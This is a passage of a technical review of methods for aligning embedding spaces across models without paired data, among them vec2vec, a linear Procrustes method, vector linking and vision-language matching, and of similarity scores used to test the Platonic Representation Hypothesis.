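Jha and colleagues also applied the translators trained on Wikipedia text to 800 tweets and 8,192 patient records, and they describe the results as robust. That seems fair for the tweets, but the results for patient records were much worse. With tweets, 13 of the 14 translations ranked the right one first at least 80% of the time (GTR to E5 reached only 53%), though the right match is easier to find among 800 candidates than among 8,192.

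| Translation | Cosine, Wikipedia | Right text first | Cosine, patient records | Right record first | Average rank, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 60% | 23 |
| Stella to GTR | 0.82 | 100% | 0.75 | 56% | 18 |
| GTE to Granite | 0.75 | 95% | 0.73 | 9% | 342 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0.66 | 1% | 1,030 |

Mapping GTR embeddings to E5 gives nearly the same cosine similarity for Wikipedia passages and patient records, but much worse retrieval for patient records. This is probably because patient records resemble one another far more than Wikipedia passages do, so an error of the same size brings a mapped embedding closer to the wrong record.

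Even on Wikipedia text, translation was harder with CLIP, a different type of encoder trained on images and captions together. Translating from CLIP's text embeddings to Granite's ranked the right text first 72% of the time, but the opposite direction did so only 35% of the time, and translations between CLIP and GTE or E5 scored 1% or less. A Granite-to-CLIP translator trained only on text could still match some captions to images. It placed the right image among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings and 0.3% for guessing. Qwen, which has 37 times as many weights as GTE, was easier. The right text came first among 1,024 candidates about 90% of the time in both directions, though training took 20 days.

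Training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between related encoders from different random starting weights, and 14 reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time. Only 3 of 15 did so between unrelated encoders. For their main results, they kept the best of several runs but didn't explain how they identified it. An attacker with no pairs would also need a way to identify the best run.

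Retrieval accuracy also depends on the amount of data. It was 92% with a million vectors each from GTR and GTE, 81% when the GTE set was cut to 50,000, and 1% when it was cut to 10,000. A stolen database of a few thousand patient records would therefore be too small to train on by itself. The tests on patient records avoided this problem because the translator had already been trained on a million vectors that the unknown encoder made from ordinary text.

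### A linear method that runs in minutes

In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) dropped adversarial training and looked for a nearly orthogonal map. He first subtracted the mean from each collection of vectors and rescaled every vector to length 1. He then built up the map from a rough match between groups of texts.

1. Sort each collection into 20 clusters of nearby vectors and compute the cosine similarities between the cluster centres.
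2. Pair the 20 centres in one space with the 20 in the other so that the similarities agree as well as possible.
3. Describe every embedding by its similarities to the 20 centres in its own space. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times and join the descriptions, which gives 600 numbers for each embedding.
4. For each embedding in the first collection, find the 50 in the second with the closest descriptions, and treat their average as its partner.
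5. Solve the Procrustes problem on these tentative pairs.

Pairing the centres is a quadratic assignment problem. If S and S′ are the two tables of similarities, we want the pairing π that maximises the sum of S(i, j) × S′(π(i), π(j)) over all i and j. The problem is hard because the value of pairing two centres depends on how we pair all the others, and 20 centres allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings. Dar used a simple search that starts from a random pairing and swaps two partners whenever that increases the sum, and kept the best of 30 attempts. Some centres presumably still ended up with the wrong partners, but joining 30 descriptions reduces the effect of these mistakes.

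Averaging 50 neighbours also makes sense for collections with no text in common, where no embedding has an exact partner. The average of 50 embeddings about similar things is a reasonable substitute for that partner.

Two kinds of refinement follow. The first maps 10,000 embeddings into the second space, averages the 50 nearest neighbours of each, and solves the Procrustes problem again, repeating these steps 50 to 100 times. This is much like the self-learning that Artetxe and colleagues used for words. The second refinement sorts the first collection into 500 clusters, maps their centres into the second space, and uses them as starting points for clustering the second collection. This shifts each mapped centre towards a real cluster nearby and gives 500 new pairs. One round improved the map, but further rounds made it slightly worse.

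Each refinement averages the new map with the old one. Averaging two rotations slightly shrinks any vector that they rotate differently, so the final map is only approximately orthogonal.

Dar tested four of the same encoders on 60,000 sentences from Natural Questions. He kept 8,192 for testing and split the rest between the two encoders being matched, about 26,000 each. The table compares his results with those that Jha and colleagues published for vec2vec, which he did not rerun.

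| Translation | vec2vec, right text first | vec2vec, average rank | Linear method, right text first | Linear method, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 1.19 | 99% | 1.02 |
| E5 to Granite | 99% | 2.20 | 99% | 1.04 |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 2.88 | 98% | 1.06 |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 2.56 | 96% | 1.10 |
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 1.10 | 96% | 1.10 |

The linear method is at least as accurate as vec2vec in most cases, and more accurate where vec2vec did worst. A run takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. Three runs for each pair of encoders gave almost identical results. Dar did not test the method on patient records, CLIP or Qwen, so it is unknown whether it has an advantage in those harder cases.

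One nearly orthogonal matrix is enough to pick the right text out of thousands, which implies that vec2vec's flexible networks were unnecessary for these encoders. But the map puts each text only roughly where it belongs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.65 between mapped and true vectors. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of about 0.84 to 1.01, compared with 1.41 for unrelated vectors at right angles. Retrieval works because every other candidate is usually farther away.

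These similarities are lower than vec2vec's partly because Dar removed the mean vector, which makes up 30% to 70% of a typical embedding's length. A large shared mean raises the cosine similarity even between unrelated texts. Neither study reports how well an orthogonal map fitted on true pairs would do, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from an imperfect search and how much from a real difference in shape between the embedding spaces.

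### Where distances agree

In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) grouped pairs of texts by their distance in a Mistral encoder's space. Within each group, they computed the correlation between those distances and the same pairs' distances in an OpenAI encoder's space. The correlation was above 0.8 for close pairs on one dataset and near zero for distant pairs.

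Distances within one group vary little, which lowers the correlation, so the encoders' large-scale arrangements may still have something in common. They very likely do, because Dar's method worked and it begins by comparing similarities between whole clusters. Averaging over a cluster may cancel much of the encoders' disagreement about individual texts.

Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation for the agreement at short range. Contrastive training, the usual way to train text encoders, pulls together two versions of the same item, such as a text and its paraphrase, while spreading the embeddings out overall. Near a given text, they approximate this trade-off as

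c · tr(G) − (λ/2) · log det(G)

G is a matrix that describes how much the encoder stretches small changes in each direction, c is the typical size of the change from one version to another, and λ is the weight on spreading out. As the encoder stretches changes more, the first term grows and the second falls. The minimum is at G = (λ/2c) · I, where I is the identity matrix, so the encoder stretches small changes equally in all directions. Two encoders with weights λ₁ and λ₂ therefore have the same short distances up to a factor of √(λ₁/λ₂), with an error that grows with the square of the distance.

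This argument assumes that the encoder is perfectly trained, that the loss is simplified, and that the two versions of a text differ equally in every direction. The last assumption can be relaxed. If the differences have some other pattern Σ, the same calculation gives G = (λ/2) · Σ⁻¹, and two encoders still agree as long as they share Σ. They therefore need to be trained with the same notion of which texts count as versions of each other. Chen and colleagues found a much weaker correlation for encoders trained without a contrastive objective.

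One method uses short distances to find the entries that two databases have in common, a task called vector linking. It starts from 15 to 30 known pairs, so it does need some paired examples. It describes each vector by its distances to small, varying sets of known pairs, giving the nearest pairs the most weight. Each time two vectors are mutual nearest neighbours under one of these descriptions, they receive a vote as a pair. Pairs with many votes join the known pairs for the next round.

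With 15 known pairs and 30% of the texts in both databases, the method found about 80% to 96% of the shared texts on five datasets, and 77% to 83% of its links were correct. An orthogonal map fitted on the same 15 pairs found at most 12%. On a collection of 5.4 million documents, with 30 known pairs, the method found 69% of the shared documents in under an hour, and 94% of its links were correct. It also worked when the known pairs came from a different dataset, so someone who can run both encoders could create the pairs from public text.

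The comparison somewhat favors short distances, because fifteen pairs leave an orthogonal map almost entirely undetermined and the rival maps were fitted without extra rounds of adding new pairs. Chen and colleagues' own method needs those rounds. In one test, it found 82% of the shared texts with them and 2% without them.

### Pictures and words

Matching a vision model to a language model is harder, because the two have never processed the same kind of input. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, reduced the problem to matching categories. For each category, such as cats or ships, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures into one point and a language model's embeddings of several phrases into another. They then looked for the pairing that made the distances among the picture points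 agree best with the distances among the phrase points. This is another quadratic assignment problem, equivalent to Gromov-Wasserstein matching when each point must have exactly one partner.

Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to check them all. Schnaus and colleagues tried 32 vision models with 27 language models, and most combinations they show matched more than the 10% of categories expected from guessing. DINOv2 models, which learned from images without captions, did best on average. They matched up to 80% of the categories in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with one language model, and all ten categories in a similar set of sharper pictures with another. How a vision model was trained affected accuracy more than its size did.

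Matching the encoders required finding the best pairing, or one extremely close to it. The table shows the average results of several search methods over repeated trials on ten CIFAR-10 categories. The cost measures how poorly the distances match.

| Search method | Categories matched | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 6.5% | 1.81 |
| Approximate Gromov-Wasserstein | 33.5% | 1.31 |
| Fast approximate assignment | 38.0% | 0.55 |
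| MPOpt, a solver from computer vision | 94.0% | 0.33 |
| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 100% | 0.32 |
| Schnaus and colleagues' solver | 100% | 0.32 |

The fast approximate method removed most of the excess cost but still got most categories wrong. The same problem probably explains why Gromov-Wasserstein matching failed on sentence embeddings. With 8,192 texts, an approximate search can get stuck on far more wrong pairings, even if the right one has the lowest cost.

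Schnaus and colleagues' solver can prove that it has found the best pairing. It computes a lower bound on the objective being minimized, then raises the bound until it equals the objective value of an actual pairing. Each round solves about N² smaller assignment problems for N categories, and the running time grows with the fifth power of N, so doubling the number of categories multiplies the time by 32. The solver reached a proven optimum for up to 40 categories. For 100, a large gap remained between the bound and the value of the best pairing it found.

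For tests with more than ten categories, Schnaus and colleagues picked subsets from two sets of 100 categories, choosing those on which the vision and language models' distances agreed best. Accuracy was high for many problems with fewer than 40 categories and dropped as they added more. These results show that well-matched groups of categories exist, but choosing them this way requires already knowing the correct pairs.

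The drop also shows that the models place some categories differently, and including these spoils the match. On one of the two sets, accuracy fell faster for DINOv2 than for CLIP, which learned from captions, or DeiT, which learned from labels. DINOv2 may capture broad differences, such as animals versus vehicles, better than fine ones. Schnaus and colleagues expect that abstract ideas such as freedom of speech cannot be matched, because they hardly appear in pictures. Categories arranged symmetrically are also ambiguous, for the same reason as the colours on a hexagon.

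Averaging pictures by category requires human labels. To avoid this, Schnaus and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the CIFAR-10 pictures into clusters, then matched the cluster centres to the category names. This labelled 51% of the pictures correctly with the best combination of models and 27% with the worst. Both figures are far below what ordinary classifiers achieve, but the matching used no labels for the pictures.

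### Rotating one cloud onto another

Instead of pairing points, one can search for the rotation directly. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, rescale all vectors to length 1, so that both clouds lie on a sphere, and rotate one cloud until its dense regions lie over the dense regions of the other. The score for a rotation is the average, over every point in one cloud and every point in the other, of

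exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the two points and σ sets how close they must be to count. With σ at 4 radians, even points on opposite sides of the sphere score 0.73, so the search responds only to the overall shape. With σ at 0.1, points 30 degrees apart score almost nothing. The method starts with a large σ and lowers it in stages, which first aligns the clouds as a whole, then their clusters, then individual points.

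Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks to classify images, then used a rotation to connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. To find the rotation, they used 1,024 images and 50 random starting rotations, and kept the rotation with the highest score. The table compares the joined networks' accuracy with the accuracy from an orthogonal map fitted on all 1,024 pairs and from latent functional maps, an earlier method that also needs no pairs.

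| Images | Fitted on pairs | Rotation without pairs | Latent functional maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.8% | 96.6% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 72.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 31.2% | 1.4% |

The rotation found without paired examples is nearly as good as the one fitted on pairs. Both networks had learned the same categories, which probably produced similar clusters. The distances between clusters must also have varied, in a similar pattern in both networks, because if all ten digits had been equally far apart, every way of matching one network's digits to the other's would have fitted equally well.

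The search is unstable, since small changes to its settings could have large, unexplained effects and many starting rotations failed to produce a good match. With σ near 0.2, the highest-scoring rotations also gave the most accurate networks, so one can recognise a good result without known pairs. This is an advantage over vec2vec, whose choice of runs is unexplained. For CLIP embeddings and word vectors, however, the method often still needed some known pairs.

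Narayanaswamy and colleagues also aligned a network trained on handwritten digits without zeros with one trained on all ten digits. The second network's vectors for zeros had few neighbours among the first network's vectors, which made the mismatch easy to spot. They made a similar comparison between DINOv2 and CLIP, which, unlike DINOv2, was trained on text. The pictures with the fewest neighbours included banners, pennants and scoreboards, which often have writing on them.

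### What pair-free matching depends on

A method trained without paired examples has no pairs to memorise, so when it finds the right text among 8,192 candidates nearly every time, the correspondence must already be present in the shapes of the two sets of embeddings. Choosing the best of several runs can make a method look more reliable than it is, but it can't raise retrieval accuracy from chance to 99%.

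The clouds may have similar shapes because they came from such similar text. Both vec2vec and the linear method were trained on two random halves of a single dataset, which shared no passages but covered the same mixture of subjects. A harder test would use one encoder's embeddings of Wikipedia passages and the other's embeddings of patient records. Søgaard and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch reduced accuracy almost to zero for word vectors.

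Training objectives are the other common factor. GTE and E5 were both trained contrastively, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and the same kind of input. The networks that Narayanaswamy and colleagues joined had the same design and were trained on the same labels. The method did not use labels to match vectors, but labels had already shaped both spaces during training.

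The best evidence that matching can work between models trained on different objectives comes from DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone and still matched language models trained on text. But that evidence covers only ten broad categories, and some of the agreement may not come from training. When Schnaus and colleagues gradually shuffled a correct pairing of pictures and captions, the agreement between the two models' nearest neighbours fell steadily. They report the same result for untrained networks with random weights.

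## Do models share distances or only neighbours?

Fitting a map is an indirect way to compare two representation spaces, since the result depends on the search method and the number of pairs. A similarity score requires no map and gives a single number for how alike two models' arrangements of points are when both models get the same inputs, or when one gets pictures and the other gets their captions. Researchers have used such scores to ask whether models become more alike as they become more capable. For vision and language models, the answer depends heavily on which score is used.

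### Three similarity scores

Put the vectors for n inputs in two tables, X and Y, as for the Procrustes problem, and subtract the mean row from each. XXᵀ then lists the dot products between every two inputs in the first model, and YYᵀ lists them for the second. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the cosine similarity between these two long lists of numbers:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. A CKA of 1 means that the dot products match up to a constant factor, so the two clouds have the same shape. (A correlation of 1 between distances, Laakso and Cottrell's measure, did not guarantee this.)

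The Procrustes distance, ‖XR − Y‖, is the error that remains after applying the best orthogonal map R. To turn it into a score, we divide it by ‖Y‖ and subtract the result from 1. Rotations, reflections and shifts don't affect this score either, but a difference in scale lowers it unless we rescale the spaces first.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses much less information. For each input, we find its k nearest neighbours in each model and compute the share that appear in both lists, then average over the inputs. The score doesn't depend on the neighbours' distances, their order, or how the remaining inputs are arranged.

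The neighbour score and CKA can disagree completely. Suppose one model places four tight groups of 20 texts at 0, 10, 20 and 30 along a line, and another places the same groups at 10, 30, 0 and 20, with each group's internal arrangement unchanged. With k = 10, the neighbour score is 1, because every text keeps the same neighbours, all from its own group. CKA is almost 0, because the groups' positions in the two models are uncorrelated. Now suppose both models place two groups of 100 texts far apart, but the second model shuffles the texts within each group. CKA stays near 1, because the gap between the groups dominates the dot products, while the neighbour score falls to about 0.10.

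### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places, using the neighbour score. Models that did well on a benchmark of varied visual tasks had similar neighbours to one another, while weak models differed more.

They then compared vision models with language models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the nearest other pictures in the vision model's space, and for its caption, the nearest other captions in the language model's space. They measured a language model's capability by how well it predicted ordinary web text. More capable models shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. CLIP, which learned from captions, scored highest, but its score fell after further training to classify images. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better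 on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The trend was clear but the scores were low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, with the original 1,024 pairs and k = 10. They got a score of 0.135, where chance would give about 0.01. This means the two models shared 1.35 of ten neighbours on average. They also point out that Huh and colleagues found only a "weak trend" with CKA.

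In a collection of just 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pictures and captions, the score fell to 0.008. Scores between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, held steady as the collection grew. In a large collection, a vision model might reasonably match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might just as reasonably match its caption with one about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also found that the score's rise with language-model capability levels off for recent models.

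Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that with k fixed, a larger collection tests agreement over shorter distances, because the ten nearest items are much closer. The low score on 15 million items therefore doesn't mean that the models agree less at the original scale than we thought. The score stays roughly stable if k grows in proportion to the collection, as Koepke and colleagues also found. Ten neighbours among 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, which is already a fairly coarse neighbourhood.

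### How unrelated models can score well

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two reasons why larger models may score higher without being more alike.

The first is width. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, in d dimensions. The dot product of each vector with itself is about d, while dot products between different vectors scatter around zero with a typical size of √d. The n large entries on the diagonal match in the two tables and contribute about nd² to the overlap. The rest cancel on average. But each table's own squared size is about nd² + n²d, so CKA comes out at roughly

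nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

This is close to d/n when d is much smaller than n. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated random vectors would have a CKA of about 0.43 in 768 dimensions and 0.80 in 4,096. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these figures, but wider models still have a higher baseline. Width also inflates CKA when two models do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that the measured CKA approaches 1 as both models get wider, if the true similarity and the number of inputs stay fixed.

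The neighbour score hardly has this problem. Two random lists of k neighbours drawn from n − 1 candidates share k/(n − 1) of their members on average, regardless of width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

The second reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model to compare with which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the highest score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs of layers. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would typically be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 768 about three. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

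### Shuffling the pairs

To estimate both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, as in the check described earlier for fitted maps, and recompute the score many times. They take a high value from the real and shuffled scores together as the threshold τ, and rescale the real score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or to zero if s is below τ. A perfect score remains 1.

Suppose the real score is 0.40 and 19 shuffles give scores from 0.22 to 0.30. At the 5% level, τ is the 19th smallest of all 20 scores, which is 0.30, so the calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. The real score is higher than all 19 shuffled scores, which would happen by luck one time in 20. Suppose a wider model has a real score of 0.60 and a highest shuffled score of 0.55. Its calibrated score is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. The wider model looks like a much better match on raw scores but a slightly worse one after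 calibration.

We also correct for depth by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and keeping the highest score over all pairs of layers, as we did with the real pairing. Gröger and colleagues used several hundred shuffles.

Shuffling can't correct for all agreement that doesn't come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding (2026)* reports that language models with random weights have representations more similar to each other than trained models do. Two untrained networks of similar design may represent a sentence similarly just because they received the same words. Shuffling destroys this agreement along with any learned agreement, so the calibrated score would count it as learned. This matters less for pictures and captions, whose raw inputs have little in common, but Schnaus and colleagues found some agreement between untrained networks there too.

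### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this test to 12 language models and 17 vision models, again with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The table shows each score's correlation with the language models' capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
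| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA and Procrustes largely disappears, while the trend in shared neighbours barely changes. (The Procrustes figures cover only the DINOv2 vision models.) The models' overall arrangements still have something in common, since CKA was above chance for all 204 pairs of models. But Gröger and colleagues no longer found good evidence that these arrangements become more alike as models improve. They therefore propose a weaker conjecture than the Platonic one. Their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on which inputs are close to which.

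They also tested whether models agree on how close the neighbours are. For this they used a version of CKA that replaces dot products with

exp(−‖v − w‖² / 2σ²)

When σ is small, only very close points contribute. At σ = 0.1, agreement was no better than chance for most pairs of vision and language models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models share neighbours but not local distances.

That setting is probably too strict to show much. On the same collection, Koepke and colleagues found that a picture and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, which is a distance of 0.63 for vectors of length 1. If the vectors had that length, the formula would give such a pair a weight of about two billionths. Almost every weight would then be close to zero in both models, so there would be hardly anything to compare. With σ at 0.5, the same pair would have a weight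 of 0.45. Agreement at that setting was above chance again, though it levelled off for the largest models.

The loss of the global trend is also open to doubt. Shi and colleagues trace it to how calibration treats the best pair of layers. The highest real score and the highest shuffled score can come from different layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a real score of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, and another has 0.45 and 0.40. Calibrating the maximum compares 0.50 with 0.40 and gives 0.17, but calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.44. If larger models have more layers with a high chance level, this could hide a real trend.

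Among the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. The figures in the table fit their explanation, since the formula that corrects for width leaves a trend of 0.65 and calibration removes it entirely. The layer search therefore probably accounts for most of that loss. It remains unsettled whether overall arrangements converge, but the evidence for shared neighbours doesn't depend on the answer.

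### Scale and distance taken separately

CKA and the shared-neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole space and depends on the size of the dot products, while the neighbour score covers only nearby points and ignores size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences with a two-by-two design.

| | Which inputs are linked | Which inputs are linked, and how far apart |
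|---|---|---|
| Local | shared nearest neighbours | shared neighbours, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | shared lines in the spanning tree | shared lines, weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. You can build one by going through the pairs of points from closest to farthest and drawing a line whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. A tree with n points always has n − 1 lines, and the overlap score is the share of those lines that appear in both models' trees.

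In the earlier example, sentences A and B were √5 apart, B and C were √8 apart, and A and C were 3 apart, so the tree consists of the lines AB and BC. Another network that put the same pairs at distances of 1, 5 and 5.5 would have the same tree and an overlap of 1, although its triangle would have a very different shape.

To bring distances in, You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour or line the weight

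exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ)

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling each space to a common size. (This τ sets how strictly the distances must agree and has nothing to do with the threshold above.) If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

They used the same 204 pairs of vision and language models and the same calibration as Gröger and colleagues. Both unweighted scores were above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. The next table shows how much of each score remained, on average, as the distances had to agree more closely.

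| Strictness | Local score | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any mismatch lowers the score when τ is small, so the scores were bound to fall. More interestingly, they also rose less with model size as τ fell. The local and global scores behaved alike except at the strictest settings, and You et al. found the same pattern with videos and captions. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both nearby and across the whole space, but much less on the distances between them.

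The first steps of the decline give a rough idea of how far the distances disagree. If the mismatch were the same for every shared neighbour, the local figures would imply that it is about 10% to 17%. An error of 10% is enough to reshuffle a list of neighbours, because distances in these spaces vary little. In Koepke and colleagues' measurements, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its neighbours in OpenLLaMA was 0.50 for the nearest and 0.40 at k = 10, which correspond to distances of about 1.00 and 1.10.

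The claim about global structure is weaker than the claim about distances, because a spanning tree is largely made of local links. The tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, since that is the shortest way to connect the point to anything else. Each of these nearest-neighbour links can serve at most two points, so they make up at least half of every tree. Shi and colleagues found that they make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The overlap between trees therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1, which may explain why You and colleagues' two unweighted scores rose and fell together almost perfectly across the 204 pairs. The models also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these grows with model size.

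### Directions from one point to another

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, argue that models share directions even where they don't share positions. They reduced each model's vectors to 500 dimensions and rescaled them so that they varied equally in every direction, a step called whitening. They then fitted one orthogonal map on 10,000 paired examples. On new inputs i and j, they measured

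cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

where a and b are the mapped vectors of the two models. This is 1 if going from i to j means moving in the same direction in both spaces.

| Models compared | Individual inputs | Averages for whole concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Vision and language | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The results cover 44 models. Untrained networks scored close to zero. Agreement between vision and language models did not depend on training with captions. DINO, which was trained only on images, scored 0.306 with a LLaMA model, compared with 0.311 for CLIP, which was trained with captions.

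Shang and colleagues also compared positions, using cos(aᵢ, bᵢ), and got only 0.36 for two language models and 0.19 for vision and language. They take the gap as evidence that directions are shared more than positions, but much of it probably comes from their procedure. After fitting the map, they added each model's own mean vector back to its points. The two means differ, which lowers the agreement between positions, but each mean cancels when we subtract one of that model's points from another. Without this step the two measures should roughly agree. Taking differences between independent inputs doubles both the average dot product and the average squared lengths of the centred vectors, so if their typical cosine were 0.73, it would stay about the same.

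The figures are more useful as a measure of how well a rotation fits held-out examples. Squaring them suggests that a rotation accounts for about half of the variation between two language models, but only about a tenth between a vision model and a language model. Even these estimates somewhat overstate how well the original distances agree, because whitening stretches each space before the comparison. Keeping only the 20 main dimensions raised agreement to 0.84 for language models and 0.43 for vision and language, which again suggests that models agree best on coarse structure.

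### How rotations succeed when distances agree only roughly

Dar's nearly orthogonal map put texts only roughly where they belonged, yet it almost always identified the right match. A calculation with random vectors shows how large the margin between right and wrong candidates can be. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.1 in size, and the largest of 8,191 such cosines, one for each wrong candidate, is only about 0.4. Dar's map achieved a cosine of about 0.6 with the right text, which is higher than all of these. Real texts cluster, so some wrong candidates come closer than random vectors would, but the right one usually still has a clearly higher cosine.

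Identifying a text's ten nearest neighbours is harder than finding its partner in the other model, because the tenth and eleventh neighbours may be almost equally close. A small error can swap them without affecting retrieval. A rotation could therefore match nearly every text to its partner even if the two models share only some of their neighbours.

The successful rotations also mostly connected two text encoders or two image encoders, but Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues compared vision or video models with language models, which is much harder. Shang and colleagues' scores of 0.73 and 0.31 show how large the difference can be, and Koepke and colleagues found that only the agreement between vision and language collapsed in a larger collection. Schnaus and colleagues did match vision and language models without pairs, but their points were averages over whole categories. Shang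 and colleagues also found better agreement for averages than for individual inputs.

However, it is an inference that the sentence encoders in the retrieval experiments agree more closely on distances than vision and language models do. The language models that Shang and colleagues tested were trained to predict text, not to produce sentence embeddings, and none of these studies applied a calibrated, distance-weighted score to encoders such as GTR and GTE. This would be fairly easy to do with You and colleagues' score, which needs only the two encoders' embeddings of the same texts.

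## Theorems on when two models differ only by a rotation

Similarity scores show how much particular models agree, but not why they agree or what training would bring them closer. Several researchers have tried to answer these questions with theorems about idealised models. Most of these theorems give conditions under which a rotation between two representation spaces must exist. Even when the rotation exists, it may be impossible to identify without paired examples, because several maps may fit two unpaired collections equally well.

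### Events that occur together

Huh and colleagues supported their hypothesis with an argument about contrastive training. They picture the world as a sequence of events, which each model observes in its own way. The model learns to distinguish events that occurred close together from events picked at random. If it does this as well as possible, the dot product of two events' representations is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

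where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. If each event has a probability of 1%, chance alone would bring them together 0.01% of the time. If they actually occur together ten times as often, the logarithm is about 2.3.

Suppose a camera and a writer both record every event, and neither gives two events the same record. An image model and a text model then learn from the same table of probabilities, so their dot products can differ only by a constant. This constant cancels when we convert the dot products to squared distances. The distance between any two events is therefore the same in both models, so an isometry maps one model's representations onto the other's.

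The argument assumes that both models have enough dimensions and are trained perfectly, and that the table of logarithms can be written as dot products. It also assumes that every record identifies its event, which is the hardest assumption to accept because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails when observations lose information like this.

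### Models that predict the next word

Most language models learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, instead of by contrastive learning. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) covers models of this form. Such a model turns the text so far, c, into a vector h(c), and has a vector w_v for each word v in its vocabulary. The probability that v comes next is proportional to exp(h(c) · w_v).

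Suppose two models of the same width k give identical probabilities for every next word after every text. If we take logarithms and subtract the value for one reference word, numbered 0, we get

h(c) · (w_v − w₀) = h′(c) · (w′_v − w′₀)

We pick k words whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models and stack these vectors as the rows of matrices L and L′. Then L h(c) = L′ h′(c), so h′(c) = L′⁻¹L h(c). The matrix L′⁻¹L is the same for every text, so one linear map connects the two models.

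That map doesn't have to be a rotation. If we double the first coordinate of every text's vector and halve the first coordinate of every word's vector, the predictions stay the same, but the distances between the texts' vectors change. The theorem also requires both models to make identical predictions for the same texts. If the predictions are only close, L′⁻¹ can magnify the differences. Two models trained on different languages don't predict the same words, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

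In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why models might represent a sentence and its translation similarly. They generated two artificial languages from branching grammars that share the upper, more abstract rules but have different lower rules and different words. The best possible predictor works up the tree from words to abstract symbols, then back down to the next word, so its middle steps involve symbols that both languages share. Transformers trained on these languages likewise had the most similar representations in their middle layers, even when each model had seen only one language.

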